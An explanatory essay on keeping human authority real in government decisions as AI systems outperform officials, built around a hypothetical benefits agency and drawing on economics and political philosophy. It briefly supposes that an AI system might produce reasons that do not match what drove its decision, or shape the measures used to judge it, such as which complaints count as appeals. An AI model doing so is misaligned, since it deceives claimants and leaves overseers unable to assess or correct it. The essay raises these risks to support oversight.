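# Keeping Human Authority Meaningful in Government as AI Outperforms People

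## What comparative advantage, authority and delegation mean

Governments make very large numbers of decisions about individuals, such as who gets a benefit, licence, visa or tax refund. AI systems can now do much of the work behind these decisions, including reading the evidence and drafting the result, and they do a growing share of it better than people. This raises separate questions about efficiency (which work people should keep doing) and authority (who has the right to decide, and whether that person really controls the result). Most of the terms used to discuss these questions are older than AI.

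In a hypothetical benefits agency that decides 100,000 claims a year, an AI system reads each file and drafts a decision with reasons, and an official signs it. Legally, the official makes the decision, because the law gives the agency's officials the power to grant or refuse benefits. If officials change only one draft in a thousand, the drafts may be excellent and officials may check every one, or officials may sign nearly all of them without reading them. The signatures would look the same in either case.

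### Absolute and comparative advantage

Someone has an absolute advantage in a task if they can do it with fewer resources than someone else. Whoever gives up less other work to do the task has the comparative advantage in it. Suppose the agency has two kinds of work, files and mediations. Files are ordinary claims that someone has to read and assess, and mediations are conversations in which the agency and a claimant try to settle a dispute.

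| | Files per hour | Mediations per hour | Files given up for one mediation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine | 100 | 4 | 25 |
| Person | 2 | 1 | 2 |

In an hour, the machine can finish 100 files or 4 mediations, while a person can finish 2 files or 1 mediation. The machine is fifty times faster at files and four times faster at mediations, so it has the absolute advantage in both. But each mediation takes the machine time in which it could have finished 25 files, while a person gives up only 2. The person therefore has the comparative advantage in mediation, despite being slower at it. If the agency moves one mediation from the machine to a person, the person finishes 2 fewer files and the machine finishes 25 more, so the agency finishes 23 more files with the same number of mediations.

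David Ricardo formally set out the principle of comparative advantage in 1817. An essay on Econlib, an economics website, illustrates it with a weaving household in Lancashire in the 1800s. The master weaver could do every task faster than the apprentice, but still left the bobbins to the apprentice because winding yarn would have taken time away from the loom.

All this depends on machine time being scarce. The essay points out that the scarce resource is time for people and compute, meaning processing power, for AI. If the agency can buy more compute, a machine mediation no longer takes the place of 25 files, and its cost is whatever the supplier charges for fifteen minutes. On the figures above, an agency that looked only at cost would hand over the mediations too once an hour of machine time cost less than four hours of an official's pay. The essay predicts that compute will stay scarce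 because chips are approaching physical limits and demand keeps rising. Yet it also cites a 280-fold fall, between 2022 and 2024, in the cost of running a system at the level of GPT-3.5, an early chatbot model. That fall seems more relevant for a task of fixed difficulty.

The machine's row in the table is invented, and real systems match it unevenly. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures them by a "time horizon". Its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that evaluators estimate how long each task takes a human expert, then work out the task length at which a given model succeeds half the time. METR's newest update, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues' *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (November 2026), puts the best models at tasks that take a person about a working week, with the length doubling roughly every 3.6 months, according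 to Faisal's *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (2026). Models did worse on work that calls for judgment. METR's staff found none of the evaluations that AI models designed for them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The lengths are also rough estimates. In January, METR (2026) had measured human times for only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and ErnestScribbler's *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (2026) found that the doubling time holds up well but that the horizons could be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Succeeding half the time is also a lenient standard. On real research work inside OpenAI, the company's *Research acceleration* (2026) puts its agents' success rate in October at 46% for tasks of two to four hours and 35% for tasks of four to eight.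 At an 80% success rate, the manageable task shrinks to about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 at Google, according to Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*. Naam is a critic of the fast forecasts and adjusted the OpenAI figure himself. The drop from a week to minutes reflects messier work as well as a stricter standard.

None of these tests used benefit claims, so they don't show how often AI would get the agency's claims wrong. A file that takes an official half an hour is a short task by METR's measure, but reliability matters more to the agency than length. The agency would get 20,000 claims wrong every year if 80% of decisions were right, and 1,000 if 99% were. Someone has to find the wrong decisions and have the power to change them.

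### Formal and real authority

Formal authority is the recognised right to make a decision, and real authority is actual control over the outcome. *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) models how differences in information can let one person hold formal authority while another holds real authority. A superior can always overrule a subordinate, but a superior who knows little about the case may well replace a good proposal with a worse one. As long as the two want roughly similar things, the superior does best to approve whatever the subordinate proposes, which gives the subordinate real authority without any formal authority. In the paper's examples, shareholders have little control over the board, top executives often rubber-stamp their divisions' projects, and the president of a country really controls only a small number of the executive branch's decisions.

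Overload and urgency make this worse. Suppose the agency employs ten signing officials, each with 1,600 working hours a year. They would have just under ten minutes for each of the 100,000 claims, but a proper reading takes thirty. An official who overrules a draft after ten minutes' reading will often be wrong, and knows it, so signing is the sensible choice. Telling the agency's officials to take more care is therefore unlikely to achieve much, because their behaviour depends on what they know and how much time they have.

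The condition about wanting similar things also applies to AI. The agency wants correct decisions under the current law, but a supplier may have tuned the system to reproduce past decisions, including their mistakes, or to keep appeals low. An official who assumes that the system's drafts serve the agency's goal has no reason to look for a difference and, with ten minutes per claim, is unlikely to notice one.

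### Expertise and the right to rule

Knowing the right answer does not give someone the authority to impose it. A retired welfare lawyer might understand the benefit rules better than anyone at the agency, but she cannot grant a claim, while the agency's newest official can. That official's authority comes through a chain of delegation. Voters elect a legislature, which passes a benefits law and gives an agency the job of applying it. The agency appoints officials, who each answer to the level above them. Skill influences who gets appointed, but it does not give anyone authority without an appointment.

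The same goes for an AI system that gets 99% of claims right. Its record is a strong reason to consult it, and perhaps to accept its drafts unchanged in most cases, but that decision belongs to the people who hold the authority.

A tool's greater accuracy does not give it the authority to decide, but it does affect how the people who hold that authority should use it. A claimant who cannot pay the rent after a mistaken refusal is no better off because a properly appointed person made the mistake. If the machine would have decided correctly, insisting on the official's judgment harms the claimant. Those with the right to decide therefore owe claimants some attention to who, or what, is more accurate, and a minister who refuses a reliable tool should have to defend the errors that follow.

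### When a signature amounts to a decision

Human authority is meaningful when the people who formally hold it have the information, time, independence and power to depart from what an AI system recommends, and answer for the result. Legal definitions of human involvement differ, but current discussions return to the same conditions. The UK Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights argued in September 2026 that a person who reviews an automated outcome must be informed and independent enough to form a view that isn't simply shaped by the system's output. In *Human rights in the loop*, Crick (2026), a scientific adviser to the UK government writing in a personal capacity, adds that the reviewer needs real permission and practical power to act on that view in the time available. *Just having a 'human in the loop' is not AI governance*, a FedScoop opinion piece about US federal agencies,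 focuses on the need for someone to accept responsibility when things go wrong.

At the benefits agency a signature can fail on any one of these conditions while meeting the others.

*Information.* The official's screen shows the draft letter and a summary of the evidence. The system has misread a payslip and counted a one-off payment as monthly income. The summary repeats the mistake, and the payslip is in a database the official cannot open.

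*Time.* The payslip is one click away, along with forty other pages, and the official has ten minutes.

*Independence.* The official has the whole file and enough time to read it, but the screen shows "refuse" at the top from the start, and everything after it seems to confirm that answer. Researchers call this automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output when other evidence should have led a person to reject it. Pressure from colleagues can also weaken independence. If a manager circulates a monthly ranking of who departs from the drafts most often, officials won't want to rank first.

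An official may lack the power to depart from the software's draft decision. For example, the official may read the payslip and conclude that the claimant qualifies, but the software accepts a different decision only with a supervisor's approval, which takes three weeks. Or the payment system may have acted on the draft overnight, before the official signed it, which makes the signature a formality.

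*Answerability* fails when nobody has to explain a decision. Suppose the official could have changed the decision but did not, and the claimant complains. The official does not remember the case, the supplier's contract excludes responsibility for individual decisions, and the director says that a trained official signed. It is just as possible that the agency disciplines an official for an error they could never have found in ten minutes, so that one person takes the blame for a decision settled by someone else's design. Both cases can be judged by a standard that Crick cites from the philosophers Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, under which it should be possible to trace what a system does to people who understand their own role in it and can bear responsibility for the consequences.

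More staff would solve the problem of time but would not change the ranking. Access to the payslip does not help an official who cannot enter a different decision. An agency therefore has to check each condition separately to know whether its officials are making the decisions.

It also has to check them at more than one level. An official with all five may be able to correct any single claim and still have no say over whether the agency uses the system or how the supplier configures it. If the payslip error affects 3,000 claims, somebody has to be able to stop the drafting altogether. FedScoop's piece emphasizes a named person with the power to suspend a system or require additional review. Claimants often know facts that no official does, and human review, a person's examination of the machine's output, can miss them. Contestability, the ability of people affected by a decision to challenge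 it and have it changed, gives the agency this information. But Crick notes that a claimant may not know that AI influenced the outcome.

### Why governments delegate, and what they can take back

Delegation means handing a decision to another person, body or system on stated terms that the delegator can withdraw. Governments delegate because the people at the top cannot make every decision themselves. If each file took half an hour, a minister would need about 31 years to personally decide the claims the agency receives in one year. So legislatures delegate to ministries, ministries to agencies and agencies to officials. Using an AI system to draft decisions adds another step after the officials.

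Aghion and Tirole identify two further benefits of giving a subordinate the final say. People put more effort into finding things out when they know no one will overrule them, and they are more willing to take a job that gives them control over what matters to them. The drawback is that the superior loses control. (Aghion and Tirole use "delegation" only when the superior can no longer overrule the subordinate, which is stricter than its ordinary use in government.) Neither benefit obviously applies to software, which reads the file whether or not someone can overrule it. Letting software decide still saves officials' time. That may be a good enough reason to let a system decide some claims alone, but the case is narrower than for trusting a capable human subordinate, and the superior loses just as much control.

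A delegation is revocable on paper if its terms state what the agency has handed over, for how long, and who may end the arrangement. It is revocable in practice only if that person also finds out when the system is failing, and if past decisions have left records good enough for someone to reopen them. The agency also needs fallback capacity, meaning the staff, skills, records and systems to run the function without the AI.

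Suppose the director learns of the payslip error in January and has the legal right to switch the system off that day. Ten officials at two files an hour can decide 32,000 claims in a year. The director can still give the order, but it would leave the other 68,000 claimants, about two in three, without a decision that year. A supplier negotiating the renewal of its contract can work this out too.

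## Working out which tasks are still worth giving to people

An agency does better to decide which work its people should keep before it depends on its drafting system, because afterward it has little freedom to choose. If only output counts, the economic answer is to give each task to whoever does it at the lower cost, person or machine. That depends on what machines can do and what their time costs, both of which keep changing.

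### How cost divides the work

Economists who study automation usually treat a job as a bundle of tasks, because a machine may do some of them well and others badly. For each task, an employer compares how much a person and a machine each get done in an hour and what that hour costs, so the faster one can still be the worse choice. The benefits agency's machine mediates four times as fast as a person, but the agency keeps its mediators as long as an hour of machine time costs more than four hours of an official's pay. If the price falls below that, the mediators lose the work, even though neither they nor the machine have become better or worse at it.

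A single agency has to accept these prices, but across the economy they depend on how much machine time is available. While machine time is scarce, it stays expensive, and people keep the tasks in which they have a comparative advantage. It is less obvious what happens when machine time becomes abundant.

### Restrepo's model

The Yale economist Pascual Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, works out where the division of tasks would end up if AI could do every kind of work and computing power kept growing. He writes the amount of any kind of work done as

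X = L + Q/α

where L is the human labour spent on it, Q is the compute spent on it, and α is the compute a machine needs to match one unit of human work. If α is 50, then 100 units of compute do as much as two units of labour. If no amount of compute could do the work, α is infinite and only the labour counts.

The model's two main assumptions are that α is finite for every kind of work and that total compute grows without limit. The first is how Restrepo defines artificial general intelligence (AGI), the knowledge of how to turn compute into any useful work. Machines may still not do everything, because α may be so high for some tasks that the compute is more useful elsewhere. The definition covers physical work, with computers controlling the machinery, and social work such as therapy. If a machine therapist lacks the human touch, α is higher in the model because it takes more compute to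 make up for it.

Restrepo then distinguishes bottleneck work from supplementary work. Bottleneck work must expand, or become ever more valuable, for the economy to keep growing. He says it may include producing energy, feeding people, logistics and science. Supplementary work can stay fixed in quantity without holding back growth, and he suggests crafts, hospitality, design and customer support as examples.

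He concludes that machines will eventually do every kind of bottleneck work, though people may keep doing some of it alongside them. If machines never did one kind of this work, growing compute would still raise output without limit, but the supply of that work would stay fixed because the number of people is fixed. By the definition of a bottleneck, an additional unit of the work would become more and more valuable, until it was worth more than the finite amount of compute needed to produce it. Someone would then automate it. Supplementary work may never be automated, because its value need not rise that far.

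### Why Ricardo's argument fails here

This seems to contradict the principle of comparative advantage, under which machines and people should each specialise. In Restrepo's slides, *We Wont Be Missed*, AI makes bread and people make wine. As AI grows, the economy produces more bread but no more wine, which nobody wants. In the chapter, Restrepo points out that Ricardo's argument never required both sides to specialise. With two countries and two goods, at least one country specialises. If the other is much larger, it makes both goods, and its own costs set their relative price.

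The agency's figures can show how this happens. Suppose every 100 claims involve 100 files and one mediation, and the agency has ten officials. With ten machines, specialisation is perfect. The machines finish 1,000 files an hour, and the officials settle the 10 disputes that come with them. Putting ten more machines on files would bring the total to 2,000 an hour, but the officials could still settle only 10 of the 20 disputes. The agency does better if it moves two of the twenty machines to mediation. The other eighteen then finish 1,800 files an hour, and the two machines and ten officials settle all 18 disputes.

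| Machines | Of which mediating | Claims finished per hour | Claims the ten officials' work is worth | Officials' share of output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 2 | 1,800 | 200 | 11% |
| 100 | 18 | 8,200 | 200 | 2.4% |
| 1,000 | 198 | 80,200 | 200 | 0.25% |

The officials mediate in every row, and this is always the best use of their time. An hour of mediation saves a quarter of a machine-hour, while an hour on files would save only a fiftieth. The agency can therefore still use comparative advantage to decide what its officials should do. But comparative advantage no longer keeps the value of their work from falling, because that value now depends on how much machine time they save. A machine-hour, split sensibly between the two jobs, finishes 80 claims, so an official's hour is worth 20 claims. Before machines could mediate, and with machines to spare, one more official's hour would have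 let the agency finish another 100.

A real agency would never reach the last row, because it needs only 1,250 machine-hours to process its 100,000 claims a year. But it buys machine time at a price set in the wider economy, where the growth continues.

### What a person's hour is worth

The table uses the formula claims per hour = 80 × (machines + officials ÷ 4). Restrepo shows that an economy in which all work is bottleneck work ends up with a formula of the same shape, output = A × (compute + the compute needed to replace everyone's work), where A is the output from one extra unit of compute. Before AGI, adding machines could make people more valuable, as when an extra machine working on files makes a mediator more useful. Once machines can do both the files and the mediation, the output of people and machines is simply added together, so another thousand machines don't raise the value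 of an official's hour.

A person's wage cannot exceed the value of the compute needed to replace them in the most compute-intensive work they can do. People who do bottleneck work alongside machines earn exactly that amount. People who do supplementary work that has not been automated earn less, because at a higher wage it would be worth automating their work. An agency should be careful about treating the absence of AI from a job as a sign that people are especially good at it, since their wages may just be too low to justify using the compute.

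The ceiling is well above zero, and Restrepo argues that workers as a group would earn more than in an economy without AI. Any representative group of them could, in principle, move to a zone without AI and produce what they produced before, so a competitive economy has to pay them at least the value of that output.

Labour's *share* of income is a different matter. Restrepo shows that it cannot exceed the compute needed to replace all human work, divided by that amount plus all machine compute. He measures both in flops (calculations per second) and cites estimates of 10¹⁶ to 10¹⁸ flops for a human brain. A billion workers at the upper figure would come to 10²⁷. If machines reached 10³⁰, the most that labour could receive would be

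10²⁷ ÷ (10³⁰ + 10²⁷) ≈ 0.1%

of all income. As machine compute keeps growing, the share tends to zero.

The figure of 10³⁰ flops is only an illustration. Restrepo puts present capacity at 10²¹ flops and cites an estimate that it could reach 10⁵⁴ in the very long run. His figures imply a thousandfold increase since 2007, and at that pace capacity would reach 10³⁰ in roughly half a century. The result is just as sensitive to the estimate of how many calculations a brain performs, which may be a poor guide to how many a machine needs to replace a worker. If a machine needed a thousand times as many, 10³⁰ flops would put the ceiling at 50%.

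Restrepo also describes two ways of getting there. If compute is scarce, machines take over each worker's least demanding tasks first, and people move gradually to the rest. If know-how is scarce, machines take over a task as soon as someone works out how to automate it. Employment in that task drops at once, and wages drop too if it was the last task that group of workers had left. The agency's mediators might see automation coming for years as machine time gets cheaper, or they might learn of it from a supplier's announcement.

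### How well the assumptions hold

Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025), in *Discussion*, their published response to Restrepo, doubt that compute will keep growing as he assumes. Annual gains in microprocessor performance fell from 52% in 1994–2003 to 4% in 2015–2018. If efficiency stops improving, more compute means proportionally more spending. They also cite an analysis of tasks that computer vision systems can already do, which found that people would remain cost-effective for decades even if the cost of automation halved every year. But they also report that better algorithms improved language models between 2014 and 2023 as much as a 22,000-fold increase in compute would have. In Restrepo's terms, α (the compute needed for a task) can fall a long way even when Q (the total compute available) grows little, so a slowdown in chips alone would do little to protect a job that consists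 of reading files.

The assumption that α is finite for every task looks shakier. Thompson and colleagues doubt that compute could replace athletes, because people watch sport for the human struggle. Restrepo replies in his slides that human sport and art have to compete with AI-made entertainment, and that even a form of art everyone considered priceless would support growing wages only for a select few. Thompson and colleagues also weaken their own objection by showing that unlimited growth requires machines to do only enough tasks to sustain it, not every human task. So even a task that machines can never take over might not give workers much bargaining power.

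Bara (2025), in *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model*, considers a different exception, physical work. Moravec's paradox is the observation that seeing, walking and handling objects, which people find easy, take far more computation than much of what they find hard. If some essential physical task has an infinite α, labour permanently keeps a constant share of income. If α is high but finite, the share still disappears, but later. In Bara's numerical example, machines take over the cognitive task after about 11.5 years and the physical one after about 92, and labour's share falls from 100% to 50% and then to zero. The dates mean little, since the example has only half a million full-time workers. Bara is also wrong that Restrepo assumes the same α for every task. The exception hardly matters for the agency, because almost all of its work is cognitive.

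Whether workers gain from AGI depends on the starting point. Restrepo compares AGI with an economy that has no automation, and Thompson and colleagues object that today's economy is already partly automated. Korinek and Suh (2024), in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, model an economy in which tasks range from simple to complex, each needs the others, and machines take over the simpler ones first. With a fixed amount of capital, wages rise at first because the tasks left to people limit total output. They fall once there are too many people for the tasks that remain. The wage is the same with no automation as with full automation, and higher in between. In one illustration, with ten times as much capital as labour, wages climb until machines can do about 80% of tasks, then drop by about 85%. Workers could therefore gain compared with an economy without automation, as Restrepo says, and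 still lose most of what they earn now.

In Korinek and Suh's simulations, if machines can do everything within twenty years, wages rise slightly, then collapse before the twenty years are up. If it takes five years, wages collapse after about three. If a burst of automation leaves many hard tasks undone by machines, wages collapse, then recover from around the ninth year as investment catches up and labour becomes scarce again. In the basic model, wages can grow forever only if there are always enough tasks too complex for machines and investment keeps pace. Even these conditions are not enough if a resource such as land or minerals is in fixed supply. When a tenth of income goes to such a resource, wages peak after about ten years in the simulation that was otherwise most favourable to workers. If automating research speeds up technological progress enough, wages can grow without limit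 even after automation has pushed them down, though Korinek and Suh expect scarce resources to hold back growth eventually in this case too.

A new job does not create work that only people can do if machines already do each of its tasks well. This weakens the hope that there will always be new tasks for people. Korinek and Suh cite earlier work by Daron Acemoglu and Restrepo in which innovation creates new tasks for people while machines take over old ones, but they answer that most new jobs recombine old operations. Prompt engineering was a new job, but it consists of defining a goal, writing text, reading the result and deciding whether to try again. The same could be said of an "AI review officer" at the agency, who would read files, compare them with drafts and write reasons.

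Labour's share of income can fall without wages falling. In the model of *Automation and Aging in General Equilibrium* (2026), the outcome depends on how easily AI can replace labour, measured as an elasticity of substitution. More AI lowers labour's share when this elasticity exceeds 1, but it lowers wages only when the elasticity exceeds 1 divided by physical capital's share of income. If physical capital's share is a third, more AI raises wages and lowers labour's share whenever the elasticity is between 1 and 3. A government that watched only wages could miss the fall in labour's share, which matters for how much governments depend on their citizens' work.

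Restrepo's model assumes competitive markets, in which everyone earns what their work adds to output. Of the model's assumptions, this one fits government least. Thompson and colleagues warn that shareholders of AI companies might gain enough political power to change how income is divided. A benefits agency departs from the assumption on a smaller scale. It pays officials on grades fixed in advance, may have only one realistic supplier, and does not lose claimants to a cheaper rival. It can therefore keep people on tasks long after a firm would have replaced them, or replace them too early without the market exposing the mistake. The model is a reasonable guide to the pressure on the agency's budget, but it is poor at predicting when the agency will give in to that pressure.

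### What organisations keep with people now

Restrepo describes the end of a process that present organisations have not yet completed. Imas, Koh and Legg, three researchers affiliated with Google DeepMind, think coordination explains much of the gap (*Organizing Intelligence*, 2026). In their model, a coder scores 9 at coding and 1 at writing, a writer scores the reverse, and the weaker skill limits overall competence. Each has a competence of 1.8 alone, but a team with equal numbers of both reaches 5. An AI that scored 3 on both tasks would outperform each worker individually but not the team. A third kind of worker scores 1 on both tasks but helps others work together, and earns more than three times as much in a team as alone. These scenarios rest on assumptions, and the same model predicts a sudden shift to large firms run mostly by AI once AI systems coordinate well enough.

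The three say AI has had no big effect on employment so far, while start-ups have become leaner and demand for experienced managers is steady or rising. They also cite a 2025 study in which teams of AI agents failed on 41–87% of tasks because agents worked at cross purposes, lost information in handoffs or failed to check each other's work. An agency that compared officials with the AI system one task at a time would miss what a good team leader adds.

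*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) identifies two other kinds of work in which people still have an advantage: checking what AI produces and deciding what it should aim for. It predicts that both advantages will be temporary. It also attributes the ability to check more to accumulated experience than to formal education. At the agency, the people with that experience are officials who have decided many claims themselves, and their number will fall each year if AI drafts every file.

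Keeping a person in the task does not guarantee a better result. *A Better Way to Think About AI* (Autor and Manyika, 2025) describes a study in which MIT researchers gave radiologists a diagnostic tool that outperformed two-thirds of radiologists, yet on average their diagnoses did not improve. They often overruled the tool when its confidence was high and deferred to it when its confidence was low. The tool could not take over the whole job because it only read scans, while radiologists also use medical histories and conversations. It also did not help them combine its answer with what they knew. Officials who have spoken to a claimant would be in much the same position if their software showed them only "grant" or "refuse".

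People who step in only during emergencies lose the skills they need to handle them. Autor and Manyika give the example of Air France Flight 447, which crashed in 2009 after its airspeed sensors froze and the autopilot switched itself off. The crew, who had little recent practice in flying by hand, put a working aircraft into a stall. Autor and Manyika advise automating a task fully where possible, and otherwise building tools that keep the person working throughout. For the agency, this could mean leaving officials a regular share of claims to decide from the start without a draft, even if a cost comparison would favor giving those claims to the machine.

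These works suggest reasons to keep certain tasks with people, but none of them measures what a sample of organisations does, so they are not evidence of normal practice.

### Work without authority

Restrepo lists decision making, national security and policing among the possible bottlenecks, and judicial work among the possible supplementary tasks. If he is right, machines end up doing much of the deciding and policing, while people may go on judging. He offers the lists only as illustrations, and judicial work may not belong among the supplementary tasks. A growing economy probably produces more disputes over contracts and benefits, which would leave a fixed number of judges with a growing backlog. But if the classification is correct, judges would keep their jobs because the economy can manage without more judging and the compute is worth more elsewhere, not because they have a right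 to judge.

The formula X = L + Q/α does not measure who controls the result. It counts an official's decision and a machine's as the same work if they are equally useful. The agency's mediators could spend every hour of the year on mediation, the right work for them by comparative advantage, and still have no real authority over any settlement, because the system has already fixed the offer and they only explain it to the claimant. Conversely, a director who spends one hour a month deciding which claims the system may handle, and who can stop it, contributes almost no labour but may control a great deal.

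It therefore helps to ask *why* a person should do each task. *Advancing AI Capabilities and Evolving Labor Outcomes* (2025) includes instructions for an AI model to do this for occupational tasks in a US database. For each of four levels of AI capability, the model judges whether a person does the task more effectively, whether the law or an institution requires a person, and whether the task loses its value if AI does it. The study's method is more useful here than any single answer, because the three reasons last for different lengths of time. At the agency, people might read unusual files better today and lose that advantage with the next version of the system. A legal requirement that an official sign each refusal stays until someone changes the law, however good the system becomes. Some claimants may value a conversation with a mediator only because the mediator is a person, and that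 preference could last or fade.

Only the first reason is about output as economists usually measure it. The other two depend on what people prefer or think right, and acting on them reduces output. Korinek and Suh model a society that reserves certain jobs for people, such as judge or lawmaker, after machines can do them. If it reserves enough of them, wages keep growing even though full automation is possible. When they simulate a government that slows automation to maximise wage growth, the loss of output is small at first, but eventually the economy forgoes almost all of what it could have produced. Reserving a few public offices would reduce output far less than slowing automation across a whole economy, but the loss would also grow as machines improve.

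The agency can make this estimate for itself. If a machine-hour falls to £4, drafting all 100,000 decisions might cost £4,000 a year. Having an official spend half an hour reading each file properly would take 50,000 hours, or £1.5 million at £30 an hour. If the system is already more accurate than the officials, their reading may add nothing to output, and cutting it would be the obvious choice on cost alone. To keep it, the agency would have to justify the £1.5 million as the price of having people decide, and show that the officials are really making the decisions.

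## Deciding which public decisions people should keep on principle

The economist Daniel Susskind describes two limits, other than cost, that would hold automation back even if machines could do everything better. A *preference limit* applies where people want a person to do the task. Computers overtook the best chess players decades ago, but spectators still want to watch people play. Similarly, a claimant about to lose her home may want to explain her situation to someone who can feel what that would be like. A *moral limit* applies where people think a person ought to do the task, as many do about sentencing an offender.

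Susskind expects preferences for people over machines to give way if machines become good enough, since few patients would insist on a human doctor whatever the difference in results. His test for a moral limit is whether the reason for keeping a person is independent of results, because a good enough machine removes any part of the reason that depends on people getting better results. But a reason that passes this test may still be outweighed when the difference in results is large. Most people would break a promise to meet a friend for lunch in order to drive an injured stranger to hospital, even though the promise doesn't depend on how good the lunch will be.

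### Who has the right to decide

Estlund's *Democratic Authority* (2007) explains why the retired welfare lawyer's expertise gives her no right to grant claims. Estlund defines authority as the moral power to require people to do things by ordering them to. He uses "expert/boss fallacy" for the mistake of inferring this power from knowing best: "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?" A doctor's right to operate comes mainly from the patient's consent. Most citizens have never consented to their government, so its power needs another justification, which Estlund argues must be acceptable to every "qualified" point of view. Mistaken views can qualify, though crazy or vicious ones don't. A state may therefore not coerce atheists on the basis of Catholic doctrine, even if the pope knows God's will. *Expert/Boss Fallacy* (Cato Unbound, 2006), Estlund's reply to Bryan Caplan, applies the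 same argument to economists. Their claim to rule fails if some citizens could reasonably doubt that they decide better.

Estlund's argument depends on accuracy more than it first appears to. Tossing a coin is a fair way to choose between two laws, but nobody would feel bound by the result. A jury's verdict binds people even when it is wrong, partly because trials tend to get the answer right. Estlund therefore defends democracy as the most reliable procedure among those that all qualified views could accept. Citizens can reasonably doubt a benefits system whose supplier publishes no test results. But if decades of independent testing left no reasonable ground for doubt, the system would seem to have some claim to authority under his theory.

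Jason Brennan argues that uninformed and irrational voters should not be allowed to vote, and *Epistocracy and the Anti-Authority Tenet* quotes his answer to the charge that this commits the expert/boss fallacy. His argument assumes only that incompetence can disqualify people from holding power, not that expertise entitles them to it. A claimant could similarly tell the agency that, although the machine has no right to rule them, neither does an official who gets one claim in ten wrong. *Estlund on Epistocracy*, a critique, also argues that Estlund's reasoning does not exclude some forms of rule by experts.

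*Authority and Expertise* offers a reply that does not depend on what reasonable people would accept. It makes sense to obey an expert to make up for one's own unreliability, but only if a policy of obeying isn't unreliable in much the same way. Officials who cannot tell a good decision from a bad one may be no better at telling a good AI system from a bad one.

Estlund's argument supports keeping the legislature's role in making the law and choosing to delegate. It doesn't require a person to decide each benefits claim, because a legislature can authorise a machine to apply the law, much as it authorises officials.

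### Power that nobody controls

The philosopher Philip Pettit defines freedom as the absence of domination. As Rost (2026) summarises his view in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, someone dominates another person if they have an uncontrolled capacity to interfere arbitrarily in that person's life, even if they never use it. A system that has never wrongly stopped a payment would still dominate claimants if it could stop one for any reason and nobody could challenge it. Better performance would not remove that power, so the argument easily passes Susskind's test.

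Pettit's argument applies to human officials as well as machines. An official whose refusals nobody reviews also dominates claimants, who would be freer under a machine whose decisions they could challenge. The argument therefore supports letting claimants challenge decisions, and letting an agency stop its system, more than it supports having a person make the first decision. If only the supplier can change how the system treats income, the supplier also has this kind of power over claimants, even though they never dealt with it.

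### Authority as a service

In *The Problem of Authority*, Raz argues that an authority is legitimate when people do better at what they already have reason to do by following its directives than by following their own judgment. He adds that getting the matter right must be more important than deciding it for oneself.

Officials already have reason to apply the benefits law correctly. If following the system's drafts helps them do that better, Raz's view favours following the drafts, and more strongly as the system improves. His condition makes an exception for choices that are more important to make for oneself than to make well. Most people would rather choose their own spouse than leave the choice to parents with better judgment, and citizens may have a similar reason to decide for themselves how much support the public owes to people who cannot work.

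Rondel (2012), in *Raz on Authority and Democracy*, objects that Raz's theory cannot explain democratic authority, because the force of a democratic decision does not come only from its soundness. Under Raz's theory, people subject to an authority need not understand its reasoning, but they must be able to judge its record. Rost raises the practical problem that a very capable system could influence the measures people use to judge it. The agency could face this problem early, because a low appeal rate shows very little if the system also decides which complaints count as appeals.

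### Someone who can answer for the decision

The most direct argument for a human decision-maker comes from the philosopher John Tasioulas (2023). *The Rule of Algorithm and the Rule of Law* argues that replacing judges entirely with AI would lose something even if the AI's judgments were correct. A judge commits to the law, applies it to the case and takes responsibility for the result. Litigants who think the judge was wrong can still value having someone answer for the decision. AI cannot commit to the law in this way, because it cannot step back and consider whether it should follow the law at all.

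The people who designed and bought the system are also responsible, but Tasioulas considers this a different kind of responsibility. They answer to everyone affected for having adopted it, while a judge answers to one person for one decision. He adds that judge and litigant guide their conduct by the same law and can each reason about it. In a lecture the same year, *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*, Tasioulas (2023) calls this solidarity and uses mercy to show what it adds. A person who gives a lenient sentence can express sympathy as someone who might have ended up in the same position, which a machine giving the same sentence cannot do. Jotwell, which reviews legal scholarship, describes a related argument by Kiel Brennan-Marquez and Stephen Henderson that some robotic judging should not happen at all.

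Tasioulas also thinks that AI gives the wrong kind of explanation. One image classifier told wolves from huskies by whether there was snow in the picture, and a system called Lex Machina predicts the results of US patent cases partly from the names of the judges and law firms. Both can be right for reasons that don't justify their answers. This is the part of his case that better AI is most likely to weaken. Susskind points out that machines may come to explain decisions better than people, who often fall back on intuition, and the agency's system already writes reasons for every draft. A narrower worry is that the written reasons may not be what produced the decision. The agency can partly test this by changing a fact that the reasons rely on and seeing whether the decision changes.

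One could object that Tasioulas compares machines with ideal judges. Real judges may rationalise decisions they have already made, and litigants can find it hard to hold them to account. He replies that human judging at least makes these values possible, which gives people something to hope for. But that hope does little for a claimant when an official signs the refusal without reading it.

He also accepts that accuracy can outweigh these values, and that they may be worth nothing if decisions regularly depart from the law. He suggests they count most when a decision has serious effects and requires someone to balance considerations on which reasonable people differ. At the agency, a fraud finding fits that description much better than a check of whether someone's income is below the limit.

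### Rost's six tests

Rost, who directs an organisation that studies the governance of advanced AI, combines arguments like these into six conditions for giving an AI system a role in government. He first tests them on existing institutions, whose overseers know less than the institution does but can still judge its work. He then applies them to an imagined AI far more capable than any human institution. This AI has a limited mandate and sincerely tries to do its job. People can override it, and its authority expires unless they renew it.

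| Condition | What it requires | Existing example | Rost's verdict on the imagined AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legitimacy | Citizens can assess the reasons for the power over them | Software that may inform but not determine sentences in Wisconsin | Fails; needs new theory |
| Accountability | The institution explains itself and faces consequences | Central banks | Fails; technical progress might help |
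| Corrigibility | People can correct it or shut it down | Roman dictators, limited to six months | Unsolved; technical progress might help |
| Non-domination | People can contest and constrain it | The European Commission | Fails; needs new theory |
| Subsidiarity | It acts only where lower levels of government cannot | National parliaments' objections to EU proposals | Fails; better design might repair it |
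| Resilience | Its failure does not bring down everything else | Financial regulation after 2008 | Fails; better design might repair it |

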